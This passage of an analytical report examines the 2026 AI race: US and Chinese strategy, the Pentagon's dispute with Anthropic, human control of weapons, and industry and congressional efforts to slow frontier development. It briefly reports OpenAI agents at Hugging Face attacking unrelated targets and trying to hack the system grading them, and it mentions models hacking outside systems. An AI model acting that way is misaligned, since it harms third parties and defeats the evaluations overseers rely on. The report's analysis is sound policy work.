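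Other American decisions do not fit a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power would be very unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware to build one. The sales make more sense if the race is for market share. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack".

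### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memo also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic's terms were incompatible with this requirement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. While the limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

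In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by declaring it a supply chain risk, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop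 using Anthropic's technology.

Two courts have since disagreed about the government's response. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

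The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that the government, rather than a company, should decide how the military uses AI. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the attorney Joel Thayer writes that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as they can a president. However, the Pentagon could have bought AI from another company without punishing Anthropic, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

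Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows how competition can weaken a safety limit, because a buyer needs only one willing supplier. If four suppliers each had a 50% chance of refusing a dangerous use and decided independently, all four would refuse only 6% of the time. Refusing can also be expensive, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Solidarity among suppliers would help, and some of their employees showed it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in support of Anthropic.

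The dispute is weaker evidence about handing decisions to AI. The department demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but that doesn't show it planned to let Claude choose whom to kill.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Its more recent plans are mainly about using AI throughout the economy. In the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. As Transformer points out, the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even this translation may overstate the aim, because the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose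 AI".

| Possible sign of a race to superintelligence | Evidence from China |
|---|---|
| The government makes it a goal | One cautious phrase in the Five-Year Plan |
| The government concentrates computing power | No concerted move to do so |
| Developers keep their best models secret | Many release open-weight models |
| Companies aim for AGI | Leaders of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba say that theirs do |
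| Companies spend enough to get there | Z.ai has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI |

The ambitions of Chinese companies are the best evidence that China is racing. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Company leaders do not set national policy, but the American race is also mostly between companies, and the United States is still generally seen as taking part.

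A shortage of chips could explain the rest of the table just as well as a lack of interest in superintelligence. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, which gives it good reason to spread existing AI through its industries even if its leaders would like to build superintelligence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the shortage is the main reason, China's strategy could change as its supply of chips improves.

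Published plans also might not reveal a secret project. Still, a large one would need chips, electricity and scientists, and Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. On balance, China's government is probably not racing to superintelligence now, but its leaders might change that policy quickly if they came to believe that the United States was about to build it.

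China's military plans are more openly competitive. The government's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and in 2022 President Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. These plans don't require superintelligence, but they could lead commanders to rely on AI sooner.

### Who promoted the race story

Many American officials nevertheless assume that China is racing to AGI. Transformer argues that technology companies spread this belief because it was useful to them, and gives examples from several years:

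- In 2017, Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz bankrolled a website that opposed a California bill requiring safety tests. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
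- In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Companies have also cited the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot catch up. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business. That does not prove either company insincere or wrong, but it gives officials a reason to seek evidence about China from people with no financial stake in the policy.

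Some people who promoted the story of a race to AGI were worried about catastrophe rather than looking for contracts. The publication Transformer traces the Biden administration's concern about losing such a race partly to research organizations such as RAND. Their funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder.

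The main reply is that the rivalry would exist without lobbying. China announced its ambition to lead in AI in 2017, and two countries that might go to war over Taiwan would want AI for their armed forces whatever Altman said. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating how intense the race was or how much winning mattered. But one of the observers it quoted was from the investment firm Wedbush Securities, and investors can also profit from talk of a race.

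This reply is right about the rivalry but does not show that the rivalry's goal is superintelligence. The closest race is between American companies, and it would continue without a Chinese threat. Lobbying probably did less to create the race with China than to shape what American officials think it is about and which regulations they think it precludes.

Their beliefs matter because China can respond to them. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant said that the first line of the AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of American restraint. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. One of them predicts that no company will actually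 slow down. This may be as much propaganda as sincere belief, but if Chinese officials believe it, they will not trust an American promise to slow down unless they can check it.

### Perimeter and launch on warning

Soviet leaders faced stronger pressure to delegate, because they feared that a nuclear attack would leave them only minutes to respond. A missile launched from the United States would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country fires back as soon as its sensors report an attack, before the missiles land. If detecting the attack takes 10 minutes and carrying out the order to retaliate takes another 10, leaders have 10 minutes to decide. In 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet officials feared that these could reach Moscow in less than 10 minutes. A first strike that fast would leave Soviet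 leaders no time to decide and might kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation.

Deciding faster was dangerous because the warnings could be wrong. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

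Soviet engineers had been working since the 1970s on a system that could retaliate even if the leaders were dead. It was called Perimeter, and it entered service in 1985. Hoffman (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, and Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, describe how it worked:

1. In a crisis, the leaders switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
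3. If they found any, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the military's General Staff. If it could, it left the decision to them.
4. If it could not, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

People therefore kept control of both the first step and the last. According to Hoffman, the Soviets considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Thompson reports that Perimeter was also meant to prevent a hasty launch. A leader unsure about a warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning was true. In this respect, automating part of the process gave people more time to think.

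Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The history supports the second point better than the first, because the Soviets automated out of fear that they would be unable to respond, but did not give a machine the final decision.

The Soviet Union lost little by leaving Perimeter's launch decision to officers in a bunker. The system would act only after bombs had fallen, so a few minutes of hesitation would not have made retaliation much less effective. Delay is far more dangerous for a ship under missile attack, and navies have long had defensive guns that can fire automatically. Both cases fit the bottleneck argument that people are most likely to lose control of the steps where delay does the most harm. Perimeter's officers had limited independence, however,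 since they would have had little information except what the system gave them.

Perimeter was easier to trust than an AI model would be, because it followed fixed rules that its engineers could read and test. Nobody can yet determine an AI model's goals by inspecting it.

### The limits now in force

American policy on autonomous weapons also allows more automation when time is short. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most weapons that would select and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks are exempt, and the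 deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive is not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive parts of it too.

Anthropic's terms were therefore stricter than the Pentagon's rule. Anthropic would have prohibited the department from using Claude to run a weapon that chose its targets without human approval, even if the weapon was lawful and had passed the department's review.

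China's position leaves a similar gap. In a 2022 working paper for UN talks, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon that someone could shut off would therefore apparently be acceptable.

The commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. Congress later declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

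The 2024 statement is neither binding nor verifiable. It was also easy to make, since neither leader had much reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and analysis behind that decision. If a president received an AI-generated warning that missiles would land in eight minutes, the president would still make the decision, but with almost no way to check the warning.

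Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). This would extend the earlier pledge from nuclear weapons to all military decisions, but no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

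Human involvement in a decision is not the same as human control over it. An officer who approves every target an AI suggests is involved but may not be in control. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could not easily tell whether the officer is in control, because a military can change its software or approval procedure overnight.

The American military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. To judge how much control those people had, an outsider would need to know how long they spent on each decision, what other information they had, and how often they rejected the AI's recommendations.

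## The attempts of 2026 to slow the race

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly called for AI development to slow down. By early December they had signed a voluntary safety agreement, Anthropic had delayed a training run, and members of Congress had made three proposals to regulate frontier AI. These events are a first, rough test of the models of racing. In Gan's model, one company's restraint only partly slows its rivals, and a pledge on speed holds only if it binds everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can last if rivals can see it and respond.

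| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agree |
| September 18 | Chatbot subscribers sue four AI companies over the slowdown |
| September | The United States and China agree to hold talks on AI |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes common limits |
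| November 30 | Amodei announces a training delay and a waiting period |
| December 4 | Anthropic responds to OpenAI's proposal |

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

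He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow AI development. Amodei hoped the whole plan would delay critical levels of AI capability by a year or two.

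The replies came within a day. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the others, had argued against a slowdown two days earlier. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts this kind of agreement, since companies that race at a loss would welcome a rule that slowed everyone. But the companies gave up almost nothing by agreeing, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would do.

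Six days after the essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

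Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint slowdown would delay better products. Gan suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but adds that the model doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless. Under Justice Department guidance, officials judge some joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until the law is clearer, companies that want a common rule have a reason to ask the government to impose it.

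### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nvidia joined five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the Accord recommends for each company:

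- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord leaves open putting the measures into law later, but it creates no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

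The signatories disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as sufficient. Huang could sign without changing his mind about a slowdown, because the Accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. In the model, a company accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least

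*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three companies, *r* = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required cut is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of it. The Accord changes none of these four quantities, so each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

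Audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work. The next table shows what happens in Gan's model if every company has to use a larger share of its computing power for safety.

| Share spent on safety | Share racing companies spend on research | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
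| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The companies offset part of the gain by speeding up, as they do when safety research becomes more productive. Writing the four layers into law would not change this, because each company would still choose its own pace.

Companies in Gan's model choose their research shares only once, so the model leaves out one way an audit could slow a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators inside a company can reassure its rival that it isn't secretly racing. The Accord's outside auditors could do the same if rivals learned their findings. But the Accord does not require companies to publish the findings, so for now Gan's conclusion seems right.

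Self-policing also depends on whether managers listen to their staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. The Accord's board committee might have heard such warnings, but the Accord would not have forced the company to act on them.

### Talks between the United States and China

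After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed both. But by October 2, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He and Xi discussed the subject again in November.

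Reports of real accidents could help the two governments agree more closely on how great their shared danger is. But a report that an AI system has escaped does not show how fast its developer is training the next one, and neither government has announced an arrangement that would let each check whether the other is holding back.

### Anthropic's training delay and waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further than in September by describing steps that Anthropic had taken alone. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to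 projects such as alignment.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the six-week delay. Its main purpose was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research, so its staff and agents can keep improving methods with the models they already have. They lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. To illustrate with an invented figure, if the new model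 would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set progress back by about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the forecasters' model slightly underestimates the postponement.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose its place at the front by delaying six weeks, even if the delay barely changed when somebody builds a dangerous system. The forecast also does not count what the company does with the time. If better security stopped a rival from stealing the model, the delay could be worth far more than three days.

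Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait, initially of 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The other columns give Lifland's medians.

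| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The wait has a larger effect than the training delay because it applies to every new model. Suppose a company produces a better model every 60 days, and each makes research 20% faster than the one before. If researchers have to wait 14 days before using each new model, they lose about 2.3 days of progress per model, or more than three weeks over ten models.

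None of this comes close to the year or two that Amodei wanted. Lifland's estimates also assume that the waiting period lasts throughout the acceleration, and that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company that could call an improved model a minor update would wait less. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

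### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that every developer could adopt. Developers would commit to not crossing them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

The limits would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a pretrained model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Models with lower perplexity are usually more capable. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called "loss".

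The proposal would give developers something like the visible safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A shared number would help because companies have no agreed way to tell who is going too fast. Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, which companies rarely share.

Anthropic responded with its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

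Pachocki had acknowledged this problem and the difficulty of comparing perplexity between companies. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They consider a perplexity limit better than nothing but worse than other ways to slow development. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would be closer to the common rule in Gan's model.

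### Whether one company's restraint slowed the others

So far there is no sign that it did. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November, two months after their leaders agreed on the need to slow down. Those releases do not settle the question, because much of the work on them may have been finished before September. A rival postponing a planned training run or reducing the share of computing power it uses for research would be better evidence, but companies do not routinely publish such plans.

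Anthropic's delay is also too recent to judge. It began in November, but Amodei did not announce it until November 30, and rivals could not respond to it before they knew about it. He also did not offer to extend the delay if others matched it, although in models where restraint spreads, each company's restraint depends on what the others do.

Gan's model predicts no visible response to such a small step. When three companies are racing, a slight slowdown makes rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than three times what each surviving company keeps. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so rivals in the model do not respond to a very small change. They slow down only when the restraint is much larger. If actual rivals did not react to this step, that would be consistent with the model but weak evidence for it, since many other explanations predict the same thing.

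Openness has spread more readily than delay. Anthropic published its own loss figures within weeks of OpenAI's, and the Accord recommended outside evaluators soon after Anthropic had promised them. Neither step required companies to give up much. With earlier safety measures, rivals likewise copied written policies more readily than expensive safeguards.

The US government has shown that it can constrain AI companies. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. But those limits applied to selling models. A company can still use models it can't sell to build the next ones, so such limits might do little to slow recursive self-improvement.

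### Objections to the companies' proposals

A rule that slows everyone equally helps whoever is ahead by preserving the existing order. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The sale went ahead at $83 a share. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the price rose about 8% to $98.85 on news of Amodei's second essay, so investors apparently did not expect the slowdown to cost much.

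Self-interest does not make the proposal wrong. Anthropic would also bear some of the burden, since it has already delayed its own model and cannot be sure that others will do the same. But the objection is a good reason for someone else to design the rule. For instance, a limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would let smaller companies catch up, while a licensing system with high fixed costs might keep them out.

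**Companies should not set the pace.** Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between evaluators at AI companies and supervisors inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because a government can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator invited by a company can only report what it finds. This seems true of the current arrangement. Amodei partly accepts the point, since he asks in his second essay for laws that would make evaluators mandatory and let the government block dangerous models.

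Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's whole race-to-the-top strategy. Amodei admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence on safety but also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz believes Anthropic's own safety standards are still badly inadequate, and if so, encouraging others to match them does little to make up for a faster race.

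**China would see the proposal as containment.** Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times saw American calls for a slowdown this way, and Amodei's terms give them some grounds. He wants to coordinate with China on safety but keep export controls on chips, and he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. According to Mowshowitz, the second essay supports three bills to tighten those controls. The Chinese government could see this as an offer to slow down together only if China stays behind.

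If restraint means staying in second place permanently, China may prefer to race, and inspections would not change that. Amodei could reply that China will accept a deal only if racing looks hopeless. Keeping a lead over China can be combined with seeking a deal, but each makes the other harder to explain.

American officials have repeatedly argued that the United States could lose to China if it slows down, and Trump promised on the day of the Accord not to "stifle" AI. Amodei answers that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A waiting period that delayed American companies by 3.5 to 5 months would fit within that lead, but a slowdown of a year or two would not. If the lead is closer to the three months that some measurements show, even the waiting period could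 use it up.

The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China turned out to be determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

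**The steps are far too small.** The mathematician Olle Häggström first compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the lower speed to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would come before the critical point, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

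Häggström is right about the size of the steps. But Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and practice with a short wait could make a longer one easier to enforce. Whether a longer wait follows depends largely on Congress.

### The bills in Congress

Amodei's second essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wants it to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause.

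Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
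| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval required before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions by models, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act comes close to a common rule on speed. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but a company could still use an unreleased model to build its successor. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Trump signed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, the period the limits were meant to slow could be over by then.

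Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

### What the public wants

Americans have told pollsters for years that they would accept slower AI progress. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible.

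Neither poll included a question about how people would choose if China did not slow down, which is the choice American officials believe they face. Both polls also came before the incidents of 2026.

The midterm elections are a better guide to how much voters care. According to Transformer, campaign groups that favored AI safety did well and those funded by the AI industry did poorly, but AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Politicians may therefore conclude that a slowdown would be popular, but that they would not lose their seats for failing to deliver one.
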